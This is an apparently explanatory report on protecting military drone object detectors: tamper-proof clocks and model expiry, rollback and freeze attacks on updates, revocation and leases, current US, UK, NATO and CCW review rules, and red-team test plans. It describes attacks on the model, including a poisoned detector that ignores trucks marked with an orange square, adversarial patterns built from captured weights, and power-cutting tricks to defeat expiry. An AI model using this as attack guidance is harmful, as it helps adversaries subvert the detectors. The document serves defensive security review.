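An enemy who captures the drone can't change even one digit of the end date without invalidating the signature, but interfering with the clock is easier.

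### Stopping the clock

Normal clock drift hardly matters for an expiry date, because a typical quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than a minute in 30 days. But a captor can disconnect the clock's battery, and many cheap computers then restart with a date in the past.

*RFC 9124*, a document by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz on firmware updates for small connected devices, says that a secure local clock must above all never run backwards, even after a power cut. A drone can achieve this by saving the latest time in permanent memory and rejecting anything earlier. But the clock may stop while the drone is off. An enemy who captures the drone with eight days of authorisation left would then have 192 hours of running time, enough for an hour a day for more than six months. If the drone saves the time every ten minutes, a captor who always cuts the power after nine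 minutes can keep using it indefinitely, because no new time is ever saved.

Enforcing an expiry date therefore requires a clock that keeps running on its own battery, preferably inside the chip that holds the decryption key. If that battery fails, the chip should withhold the key until it receives a trustworthy time from outside. The army would have to accept some false alarms, because a worn-out battery would disable the detector on a drone that nobody had captured.

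Time received from an outside source also needs a signature. The deployment guidance for Uptane, a standard for securing software updates in cars, advises against using civilian GPS as a secure time source because attackers often forge its signals. A ground station could instead sign the time together with a fresh random number from the drone, much as in attestation. This works before take-off but not after capture, when the drone has only its own clock.

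Setting a clock forward is also an attack, because it makes a valid authorisation look expired. If the drone accepted a forged GPS date of 2030 and then refused to turn its clock back, its detector would be useless until somebody repaired it. Under Uptane's rule, a device rejects any time earlier than one it has already received under the same signing key. If someone steals that key, the owner replaces it and the device resets its clock to a minimal value, so the next genuine message can correct it.

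### Counting flights, hours and versions

The army could also limit how much a drone uses its model, instead of relying only on the calendar.

| Method | What it limits | Main weakness in enemy hands |
|---|---|---|
| Protected clock | Calendar time | The captor may stop it or drain its battery |
| Counter that only increases | Return to an older version, or the number of starts | It does not measure time |
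| Mission limit | Number of flights | One "flight" on a workbench can last for days |
| Operating-hour limit | Time switched on | The allowance lasts for years if the drone stays off |
| Key for one mission | Access to the model after that mission | The captor may find the key still in memory |

Some chips count by blowing tiny fuses, each of which can blow only once. This suits version numbers, which change every few weeks, but a counter of hours would soon run out of fuses. Security chips often provide counters that can advance many more times.

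A mission limit has to allow for some drones flying more often than others. The army's drones average three sorties each in 30 days. If sorties were assigned at random, a limit of five would ground about one drone in 12 before the 30 days ended, and a limit of eight would ground about one in 260.

A limit of eight flights would severely restrict an enemy who wanted to fly the drone, but not one who wanted to study its detector. Even if the drone capped each flight at an hour, the detector could process 720,000 images in eight hours at 25 a second, enough to run the query attack described earlier about 60 times.

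Single-mission keys protect the model better if the ground crew re-encrypts it with a new key after every flight. Otherwise, an old key still decrypts the current file. Encrypting a few tens of megabytes should take a second or so, but the crew needs a secure way to receive or generate the keys.

These methods work best together. For example, combining a clock with a limit on the number of starts would defeat a captor who keeps cutting the power, because each restart would use up one of the allowed starts.

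### Old versions and withheld news

An enemy can also interfere with updates to drones that the army still controls. In a rollback attack, the enemy sends a drone an older version with a genuine signature. In a freeze attack, the enemy keeps resending information the drone has already received, so the drone can't detect that a newer version exists.

The Update Framework, a specification begun in 2009 for securing software updates, counters rollback and freeze attacks with small signed metadata files, each with a version number and an expiry date. A device must not replace a metadata file with a lower-numbered one, which blocks rollback, and must not trust an expired one, which limits how long a freeze can last. The framework's *Security* page gives the principle that trust should expire if nobody renews it.

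The expiry times in this table are the ones Uptane suggests for the automated server that sends cars their instructions:

| Metadata file | What it contains | Suggested expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that may sign the other files | About a year |
| Targets | Hashes and sizes of the software files | About a day |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | About a day |
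| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot | About a day |

The device checks the root file first, then the timestamp, snapshot and targets files, and finally the software. Using separate keys for these files limits the damage if one key is stolen. The timestamp must be signed often, so its key is usually kept on a connected computer, where an intruder is more likely to reach it. A thief with that key could keep announcing an old snapshot until the snapshot expired, but could not approve a new model.

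Uptane adapts this design for vehicles by using two servers. The first holds approved software that people have signed with keys kept off the network. The second automatically signs instructions that name each device and the software it should install. A car's main computer installs an update only if the signed information from both servers matches, so an intruder who controls just one server can't install their own software. The army could have its approval office run the first server and a drone base run the second.

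Version numbers alone don't protect a device that has long been offline. Suppose a drone returns from repair with version 7.1 after the army has moved to 7.3. The enemy offers it 7.2, which has a known weakness but a higher number than the installed version. Moran and colleagues propose an expiry date against this attack, but warn that a device with a faulty clock may still accept the old update as new.

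An enemy with stolen signing keys can publish metadata with a huge version number, which makes the drones reject every genuine update as a rollback. Under The Update Framework, the owner recovers by issuing new keys, which makes each drone delete its stored timestamp and snapshot files.

The army would still have to add its own check of the expiry date before loading the model, because in The Update Framework an expired file stops a device from accepting an update but does not stop installed software from running. Uptane excludes physical tampering from its scope, as do Moran and colleagues. Their rules protect a working drone from an enemy on the radio link, but a captured drone depends on its hardware for protection.

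### Ten days without contact

Suppose drone 207 carries version 7.2 and loses contact at noon on 22 November. Every day at noon, the army signs a status statement that identifies the newest version and serves the same purpose as the timestamp file. Each statement is valid for seven days because a technician may need several days to carry it to a forward base.

| Date | Event | What drone 207 does |
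|---|---|---|
| 22 November, noon | It receives statement 326, which names 7.2 as the newest version | Operates normally |
| 25 November | The army releases 7.3, valid until 24 December | Operates normally, without news of 7.3 |
| 29 November, noon | Statement 326 expires | Warns the crew that it may be missing an update |
| 30 November, midnight | The authorisation for 7.2 ends | Keeps marking vehicles, with a stronger warning |
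| 2 December, noon | Contact returns, with statement 336 and version 7.3 | Checks and installs 7.3, then stores 73 as its lowest acceptable release |

Suppose the enemy controls the link on 2 December and replays statement 328, which the army signed on 24 November, the day before it released 7.3. Its number is higher than 326, so it passes the version check, but it expired on 1 December and the drone rejects it. The same replay would have worked on 30 November, and the drone would have cancelled its first warning for a day. Because each statement is valid for seven days, the enemy can pass off an old one as current for at most that long.

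After the drone has installed version 7.3, the enemy may send it the genuinely signed files for version 7.2. The drone rejects them because their number, 72, is lower than the installed version's, 73.

Both defences would have been weaker if the drone had spent the ten days switched off with its clock stopped. On restart, the clock would still read 22 November, so 7.2 would appear to have eight days of authorisation left and statement 328 would appear fresh. The ground crew should therefore supply a signed time before the first flight.

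The army may also have changed its signing keys during the drone's ten days out of contact. The Update Framework handles this by keeping every past root file available. Each new root file is signed with both the old keys and the new ones, so a drone with root file 4 can check file 5, then use file 5 to check file 6, and catch up without returning to the factory.

### Expiry and revocation

Revocation can take effect much sooner than expiry, but only on devices that receive the news. Suppose the army learns at the end of 5 November that the enemy has a readable copy of 7.2, which has 25 days left. A revocation notice reaches 380 of the 400 drones within a day, while the other 20 stay out of contact. Counting each day that a drone keeps using the exposed version as one drone-day, the totals are:

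| Policy | Maximum use of the exposed version after 5 November |
|---|---|
| Expiry alone | 400 × 25 = 10,000 drone-days |
| Revocation and expiry | 380 × 1 + 20 × 25 = 880 drone-days |
| Revocation alone | No limit for the 20 drones out of contact |

The army needs both. Revocation does most of the work when somebody notices the loss, and expiry covers the drones that miss the notice.

A lease falls between the two. Microsoft describes releasing a model to a device as a renewable lease, which ends when fresh evidence about the device no longer matches its approved state. Within the 30-day authorisation, the army could give each drone a seven-day lease and extend it at every contact. To withdraw version 7.2, it would stop extending the leases, and every drone with a working clock would stop using that version within a week. However, an enemy could also disable the model by blocking renewals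 for a week, instead of a month.

### When the enemy jams renewals

An enemy who jams renewals can switch off a detector without ever touching it, so jamming is an attack on availability. Uptane calls the simplest form a drop-request attack, in which the attacker blocks the traffic. In a slow retrieval attack, the attacker lets data through just fast enough for both ends to register a working connection. Devices should therefore monitor download speed as well as whether a connection exists. The Update Framework accepts that an attacker who controls the link can always block updates, and requires only that the device detect the problem.

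Longer leases make jamming harder. If a drone has a chance $c$ of making contact on any day, and the days are independent, the chance that it misses every renewal during a lease of $L$ days is:

$$(1-c)^L$$

With a 50% chance of contact each day, a seven-day lease would lapse for lack of contact less than 1% of the time. If jamming cut the daily chance to 10%, the figure would be 48% for a seven-day lease, 23% for 14 days and 4% for 30 days. Real jamming often lasts for days, so long gaps are more likely than these figures imply.

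Renewals are easier to deliver than new models because they are much smaller. A renewal with its signature might take 200 bytes. Over a link slowed by jamming to 100 bits a second, it would arrive in 16 seconds, while a 5-megabyte model would take more than four days. The crew could also deliver a renewal by cable, or print it as a square barcode and hold it in front of the drone's camera. The drones in the example return to a crew between flights, so jamming should rarely stop their renewals. An unattended ground sensor that nobody visits for months is much more vulnerable to losing its renewals to jamming.

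Easy renewal also makes it tempting to keep extending an old version, so the approval office should decide on each extension of the 30-day authorisation. A base could extend the shorter leases automatically.

### What should happen at expiry

The Update Framework leaves many errors for the system that uses it to handle, so the army has to choose what its drones do when the expiry date passes.

| Response | Advantage | Risk |
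|---|---|---|
| Warning | The crew keeps a useful tool | People learn to ignore it |
| Reduced function | The drone loses only its riskiest functions | The crew may not know which functions remain |
| Return home | The army keeps the drone | The enemy may follow it to the launch site |
| No next mission | Nothing changes in flight | A unit may lack drones when it needs them |
| Immediate stop | The old model makes no further errors | The drone may crash or come down in enemy territory |

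Stopping the model as soon as it expires is the most dangerous choice for an aircraft. A drone that also uses the model to avoid obstacles or find a landing place could fall on people below. If it comes down behind enemy lines with a charged battery, the decrypted model may still be in its memory, and the expiry rule, which was meant to limit the effects of capture, would have led to the drone's capture. Automatic return is also risky, because an enemy who could forge the date might send a whole group of drones home in the middle of an attack.

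In The Update Framework, a device records the time once, when an update begins, and uses it for every check during that update, so a file that was valid at the start can't expire halfway through. A drone could likewise record the time at take-off and use it for the whole flight. If no flight lasted more than an hour, the model would run at most an hour past its expiry date, which is negligible in a 30-day lifetime. Uptane similarly suggests waiting to install an update until the vehicle is in a safe state, such as parked.

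For the example army, the best default is probably to finish the flight, keep marking vehicles for a limited period, and then refuse new missions unless a commander overrides the lock. The earlier suggestion to bar automatic targeting with an expired model fits Microsoft's advice to require independent approval, an interlock or fail-safe behaviour for irreversible actions.

Expiry is also a problem when nobody will produce a successor. Moran and colleagues advise that the last firmware a company issues should have no expiry date, so that its customers' devices keep working. This makes sense for a household appliance but not for a military detector, which goes out of date.

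### Copies on other hardware

An expiry date on a drone cannot restrict the use of weights that an enemy has copied to another computer, because the program and chip that check the date remain on the drone. An enemy who can replace the drone's software may not need another computer, because they can delete the date check.

Expiry can still prevent some copying if the security chip erases the decryption key when the authorisation ends. Suppose the enemy can't extract the model until a captured drone reaches a laboratory, which takes five days. If the authorisation lasts 30 days and losses are spread evenly over it, only drones lost in the last five days, or one in six, would arrive with the key already erased. A three-day lease on the key would protect the model on every captured drone if the clock kept running and the enemy could not obtain a renewal. The army would then have to reach every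 working drone at least once every three days.

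## What do current rules require of military AI security reviews?

An army is more likely to encrypt its drones' models, keep provenance records and set expiry dates if an official has to check for these measures before the drones enter service. Four kinds of official review could include this check. The table describes these reviews in the United States, which has published unusually detailed rules.

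| Review | Main question | Who conducts it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity authorisation | Is the security risk of running this system acceptable? | A senior official responsible for the system | Use of the system, or its connection to a network |
| Operational test | Does it work for ordinary troops in realistic conditions? | Test organisations in the armed services, with a Pentagon office overseeing large programmes | Full-rate production in a large programme, until the testers finish |
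| Weapons approval | May the military develop and field this autonomous weapon? | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Development, and later fielding |
| Legal review | Would international law prohibit its use? | Government lawyers, usually military ones | Acquisition or use of an unlawful weapon |

A poisoned detector, such as the one that ignores trucks with an orange square on the roof, could pass all four reviews. The authorising official might inspect passwords, encryption and the update server without testing the model's outputs. The test crews would probably fly over trucks without orange squares. The senior officials would concentrate on human control over the use of force, and the lawyers would rely on the testers' accuracy figures. Each reviewer could do a competent job and assume that another had looked for backdoors.

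According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up the fielding of counter-drone systems. The memo deals separately with permission to operate and connect a system, access to radio frequencies, weapons safety and legal review. Lawyers should finish their review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. ExecutiveGov doesn't report a definition of "material change", so it is unclear whether retraining a model would count as one and could allow another safety review.

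The memo also allows time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. These approvals have an end date because their paperwork is unfinished, so they do not address the risk that the enemy has captured a copy of the model. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version in November, so some details may have changed since September.

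### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use, in some or all circumstances, of any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt. Britain, Russia, China and Ukraine are parties. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

Each state chooses its own reviewers and procedure, and has no duty to publish the results. The article does not mention tampering, capture, provenance or expiry. Security still affects the review, because a reviewer has to judge whether troops can use the weapon to attack military targets without also attacking civilians. If an enemy can easily make a detector label buses as military vehicles, a lawyer who sees only the detector's accuracy on unaltered images may reach the wrong conclusion.

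The word "new" is hard to apply to a model that changes every month. A legal review of every version would be thorough but slow. If each review took 10 days and each version was used for 30, the army would have to finish a version at least 10 days before it was due to enter service. It could do this by keeping one version in reserve, as described earlier. It would be quicker for the lawyers to approve a range of changes in advance and review only versions outside it, but the army would then need a reliable way to identify those versions.

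### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main US rule on weapons approval is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the reissue that the directive neither bans such weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". Developers must pass a senior review or qualify for an exemption.

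Both versions require "appropriate" anti-tamper mechanisms in hardware and software, but they describe one of the dangers differently. In 2012 the Department of Defense asked for safeguards that matched the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". In 2023 it replaced loss of control with "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

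The newer wording is broader in one respect, because an intruder who alters a detector through the update channel interferes with the drone even if the army still controls its flight. But "loss of control" better described an enemy taking a crashed drone to a laboratory, which may not interfere with its operation in the ordinary sense. The change may matter little in practice, because the duty to include anti-tamper mechanisms remains. The word "appropriate" probably matters more, since it lets developers and reviewers judge how much protection is needed.

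The 2023 version also requires that relevant personnel be able to understand and audit the technologies and data sources used. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, links this new clause to the rise of deep learning since 2012. A signed provenance record would be a good way to meet the requirement, but the clause does not mention hashes, signatures or any particular record.

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms. If the example army were American, its reconnaissance drones would need no senior review, even if artillery crews fired at the trucks the detector marked. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for applying only to the Department of Defense and not to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

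Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly the reviewers apply the anti-tamper clause. In October 2023, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had undergone or would undergo the review. Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. Congress set notification requirements for waivers in *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, which should at least make them harder to grant unnoticed.

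On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum as accelerating the adoption of AI while ensuring that fielded systems are robust, steerable and controllable. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that a quick rewrite could do both. In a letter to Hegseth, he asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

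### The defence act for 2026

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress also gave the defence secretary 180 days from 18 December 2025, or until mid-June 2026, to develop a security policy for the department's AI systems. A report was due by 31 August. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met either deadline.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists some of the risks that the policy must address, including counterfeit parts, data poisoning, unauthorised access and jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its restrictions). The list does not include captured hardware or outdated models, although "unauthorized access" could cover an enemy who reads a captured drone's files.

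To extend security duties to contractors, Section 1513 tells the Pentagon to develop a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it buys. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the Pentagon must then write the framework into its purchasing rules and its cybersecurity certification programme for contractors. Contractors have no duty under the framework until it does. The framework could close a serious gap, because a developer holds the weights before the army signs them.

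In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the U.S. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits. This is sensible as long as officials count the benefit to the whole fleet, not just to one cheap drone.

A more general, Pentagon-wide assessment framework for developing and buying AI models is due by June 2027. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), it will include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. By that deadline, an army that followed the 30-day schedule would have replaced its detector about 18 times since the act became law.

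Two existing Pentagon rules come closer to measures discussed earlier. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports one on provenance: since 8 September 2026, software teams that use AI have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. This rule would cover an AI tool that helped write the drone's preprocessing code but would not, by itself, cover the detector on the drone.

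The other rule, the Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015, amended 2018), concerns capture. It sets policy for protecting "critical program information", meaning the parts of a weapon that give US forces a technical advantage. Anti-tamper engineering aims to prevent or delay an enemy's efforts to study, copy or alter those parts. But somebody must first decide that the model is critical, and a detector built from a public model might not seem to qualify, even though it would be valuable to an enemy who captured it.

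Congress may add more rules in the act for 2027. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It also contains a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. A Senate proposal would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Specialists in such a command could test drones faster, but they might face pressure to approve what their own command wants to field.

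### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's main rulebook for military AI is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It puts into practice a 2022 policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. One of that policy's five principles requires military AI to be reliable, robust and secure, and requires the ministry to keep testing systems as they change or move to new settings. That would cover a detector trained in summer and flown over snow, but the principle sets no maximum period of use and does not mention captured equipment.

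NATO adopted its principles for responsible use of AI in 2021 and revised its AI strategy in 2024. The principles call for clearly defined uses, with testing of safety, security and robustness across a system's whole life cycle. They also call for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These are political commitments, so no one can fail a review for breaching them until member states turn them into national rules.

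In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged states to keep weapons under human control, avoid using immature technology and limit the spread of military AI. These are diplomatic positions and do not include a test that a particular model has to pass. The Chinese military may well have detailed internal requirements, but it does not appear to have published them.

### The Geneva negotiations

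The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that sets the time limits on scattered mines, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles. Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, the risk that terrorist groups will acquire the weapons, and the risk of proliferation.

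Principle (f) addresses hacking and physical security together more directly than any of the other international texts. But it does not bind states, and a government could satisfy it by considering a risk and doing nothing about it. It also names terrorist groups, while an army at war is more likely to lose a drone to an opposing army, which usually has better laboratories and more reason to study the detector.

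The chair of an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told delegates at the United Nations that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but had not settled whether they should be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

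The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that the month before, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee.

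Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule.

Even a successful treaty might not cover captured models. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict others. A weapon with a hidden backdoor is unpredictable to its owner, but a reviewer could not apply the ban to a weapon whose backdoor nobody had found. To cover capture, negotiators would probably have to turn principle (f) into a specific duty.

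### Voluntary guidance

Some voluntary guidance is more precise than the binding rules. The NSA calls for a full evaluation of every new model version, whereas Directive 3000.09 requires a new review only after substantial changes. Another example is SAFE-AI, published in 2025 by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. It matches threats to AI systems, such as poisoned training data, with security controls in a general NIST catalogue. Reviewers can therefore add AI threats to a familiar cybersecurity assessment.

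Suppliers can ignore such guidance unless a government writes it into a contract or makes it a condition of authorisation. The table compares what the main official texts mention. The entry for section 1512 is based on the Congressional Research Service's summary.

| Text | Binding? | Tampering | Capture | Provenance | Expiry | Review after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | On the Pentagon | Yes | Not by name | Auditable data sources | No | After substantial changes |
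| Section 1512 | On the Pentagon | Poisoning and counterfeit parts | Unauthorised access | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Article 36 | On parties to the protocol | No | No | No | No | Only if the change produces a new weapon |
| UK reliability principle | On the Ministry of Defence, as policy | Security in general | No | No | No | Yes |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Security in general | No | Traceability in general | No | Testing throughout a system's life |
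| CCW principle (f) | Political commitment | Hacking and false data | Physical security and acquisition by terrorists | No | No | No |

### Are the existing rules enough?

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, said before the revision that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating definitions within the existing directive. On this view, general rules stay useful longer than detailed ones, because a requirement for "appropriate" anti-tamper mechanisms can cover attacks unknown in 2023. A list of approved defences might still include a method of disguising model weights that researchers have since broken.

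The cybersecurity rules support this argument more strongly than the directive does. NIST's catalogue already includes controls for provenance, tamper resistance, changes to a system and the periodic renewal of its authorisation. A US official could use them today, without a new law, to refuse permission for a drone that stores its detector unencrypted. The official would need only the expertise to ask for the right evidence and enough independence to refuse.

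CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the directive should define autonomous weapons more widely, to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons as well as the drone or missile that strikes. Its proposal has two versions, which would treat the example army's detector differently. The formal definition covers software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude the detector because it only marks vehicles for an operator. But CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include the detector. This second version would close the gap for unarmed drones, but it might also send thousands of minor software tools to the same few senior officials.

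The case that existing rules suffice is fairly strong for tampering, because several reviewers already have the authority to demand protection, but weaker for capture and expiry. None of the texts in the table requires anyone to consider, after a drone is lost, whether the rest of the fleet should keep using the same model. An army could require this without waiting for an act of Congress or an international agreement, by making it a condition of the authorisation to operate that it already issues. The authorisation could name an official who must decide within a set number of days of each loss, and set a date on which it expires unless renewed.

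## How should a reviewer test a military AI system?

A reviewer should test the system itself as well as read its documents, because a weapon can have the right security features and still be easy to break into. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes many such cases. Between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the major weapon programmes they tested. Two testers got into one weapon system in an hour and had full control of it in a day. Another system restricted what each user could do but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and use it.

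Some programmes had left known flaws in place. One programme had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control. Officials said they had found a solution and blamed contractor error for the failure to apply it. A reviewer should therefore repeat every test that a system failed last time.

These findings are old and concern ordinary software, not machine-learning models. Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress* reports that a later GAO audit found progress, but also contracts with missing or unclear cybersecurity requirements. A supplier may refuse to hand over weights or training records for testing if its contract doesn't require it to.

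### A review of the example detector

The review below is a synthesis of the measures discussed so far, applied to the example army's drones. It is not an official checklist.

| Question | Evidence to demand | Test | Result that should block fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version is on the drones? | Signed record with a hash for every file | Hash the files on ten randomly chosen drones, using the reviewer's own equipment | A mismatch that nobody can explain |
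| Where did the data and base model come from? | List of suppliers and of everyone who could change the data | Trace 100 random images to their source; scan the converted model for backdoors | An untraceable batch of training images, or an unexplained scan result |
| Can an enemy with the weights hide a truck? | Results of all earlier attacks, including failures | Give attackers the weights and preprocessing code, then fly over trucks carrying their best patterns | Patterns hide trucks more often than the agreed limit |
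| Can someone alter the stored files? | Design of secure boot and signature checks | Change one file at a time | The drone runs an altered file |
| Can someone alter the model in memory? | Memory protections and the interval between checks | Change a weight in the running copy | The change goes undetected beyond the agreed time |
| What can a captor read? | List of every file and key on the drone | Give attackers an intact drone | They find a key that works on other drones, or read the model sooner than the design allows |
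| Are updates safe? | Names of key holders and where they keep the keys | Send altered and outdated updates; interrupt a genuine one | The drone installs a bad update or can't restart |
| Does authorisation expire? | Clock design, end date and planned response | Cut contact and stop the clock | The drone ignores the date, or disables a valid model |
| Can the army withdraw a version? | Name of the official who decides; list of drones carrying the version | Announce a pretend capture and time the response | Nobody has authority to act, or connected drones keep the version past the deadline |
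| Can investigators reconstruct a flight? | Description of what the drone logs | Ask a unit which version flew on a given day and what warnings it gave | The unit can't identify the version |
| Does the drone fail safely? | Planned response to each kind of failure | Crash the detector in flight over a test range | The drone becomes dangerous, or the operator can't tell that the detector has stopped |

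The last row covers a fault that is easy to overlook. If a crashed detector draws no boxes, the operator's screen looks the same as it would over an empty road.

A captured drone's flight logs could lead the enemy to its launch site. To prevent this, the drone can encrypt each log entry with a public key while the matching private key stays at headquarters. The drone can then keep adding entries, but neither it nor its captor can read the old ones.

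The army should set the numerical limits before testing starts. Otherwise a team that has spent months on a detector will be tempted to accept whatever score it gets. The army can still accept some weaknesses by narrowing the permitted uses. For example, if nobody knows what images the public base model was trained on, the army might accept a detector that marks vehicles for an operator, but not one that selects targets.

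The reviewer also needs test images that the developer has never had. If the developer's training and test images come from the same flights, the detector can score well by recognising familiar roads and light. Courtney notes that the Pentagon's testing manual requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. But neither the manual nor the 2026 defence act makes red-teaming, in which testers act as the enemy, a formal stage of AI model testing. Courtney warns that a system could pass its operational tests and still be vulnerable to deliberate attack.

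### Giving the red team a drone

For the capture exercise, the reviewer first picks drones at random from an ordinary unit, because a developer might prepare a special one. The red team needs several, since it may damage or erase the first. One should arrive switched off and another switched on with a charged battery, as if it had landed intact.

The red team works without help for the first five days. The reviewer then gives it whatever it has not found, such as the model's structure or weights. This keeps one strong defence from taking up the whole exercise and shows how much damage would follow if an enemy broke it. The team records when it first reads the settings, the model and any keys. It then uses the model to design an adversarial pattern and tests the pattern against a different drone.

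The main result is how long the red team takes to produce a working pattern after receiving a drone. The fleet calculation assumed 20 days. If the red team needs only eight, the chance that an enemy has a working pattern before a 30-day version expires rises from 55% to about 83%. The army could bring it back to 55% by shortening the lifetime to 18 days, or it could improve the drone's protection and repeat the exercise.

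The time needed to break into a system matters much more for a model that the army replaces every month than for an aircraft that will serve for decades. A Pentagon test official told GAO that this time is a poor measure of security because a determined enemy can spend months or years on a system, which is a fair objection for the aircraft. The red team's result shows only that exploitation can take as little as eight days, and an enemy laboratory with more people, or with experience from earlier captures, may be faster.

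### Loading an unapproved model

In the substitution exercise, the reviewer offers a drone a series of files that it should refuse. Each one tests a different safeguard.

| What the reviewer offers | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| Version 7.2 with one weight changed | Hash check |
| A new model signed with the reviewer's own key | Signature check |
| Version 7.1 with its genuine signature | Lowest acceptable release number |
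| Version 7.2's weights with 7.1's preprocessing code | Single signature over the whole list of files |
| An authorisation for drones 201 to 212, loaded on drone 300 | List of permitted devices |
| A model in an outdated file format | Loading software that refuses old formats |

Smith and Ingram describe the weakness behind the last row. Keras, a popular machine-learning library, added a safe mode that blocks hidden code in model files. But to stay compatible with older models, it still loaded the old, vulnerable code when a file came from an earlier version. A drone with fully updated software could therefore still be vulnerable to an old attack.

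The substitute should be harmless but easy to recognise if it runs. For example, it might label every vehicle "TEST". The reviewer tries each file through every route, including the radio link, a technician's cable and a replacement drive. The drone should reject the file, record the attempt and keep using the approved model. The reviewer should also offer a genuine update, because a drone that rejects everything would pass all the other tests.

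Technicians should take part in the test without knowing which files are bad. If one of them can override a rejection to get a drone ready for the morning, an intruder with that technician's password can do the same.

### Cutting contact until the model expires

For the expiry exercise, the reviewer takes 12 drones at a forward base and stops all radio and cable updates. Four keep flying over a test range, four stay switched off, and four have their clock batteries disconnected. The flying drones should give the two warnings described earlier and then, a week after the authorisation ends, refuse new missions unless a commander overrides the lock. The switched-off drones should respond the same way when they restart. Those without a working clock should not run the model until they receive a signed time.

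The reviewer should have one drone in flight when the authorisation ends, to confirm that it finishes the flight normally. When contact returns, the reviewer first replays an old status statement, which every drone should reject, and then sends the genuine one.

Engineers can rehearse all this in a few days with a test authorisation that lasts 24 hours. The full exercise takes more than five weeks, but it can expose problems a short one would miss, such as weak clock batteries or crews who have stopped noticing the warning. The reviewer should count the sorties the unit loses as well as the drones that keep an expired model. Too many lost sorties would also be a reason to change the design, since units would soon look for ways round the lock.

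### What the numbers prove

Suppose the detector finds the truck on all 300 test passes. Its true failure rate is unlikely to be zero, but the test limits how high that rate could plausibly be. If the detector fails with probability $p$ on each pass, and the passes are independent, the chance of 300 successes is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

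A detector with a failure rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of completing 300 passes without a failure. One failure in those 300 passes would raise the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate from about 1% to about 1.6%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the army would need about 3,000 passes without a failure.

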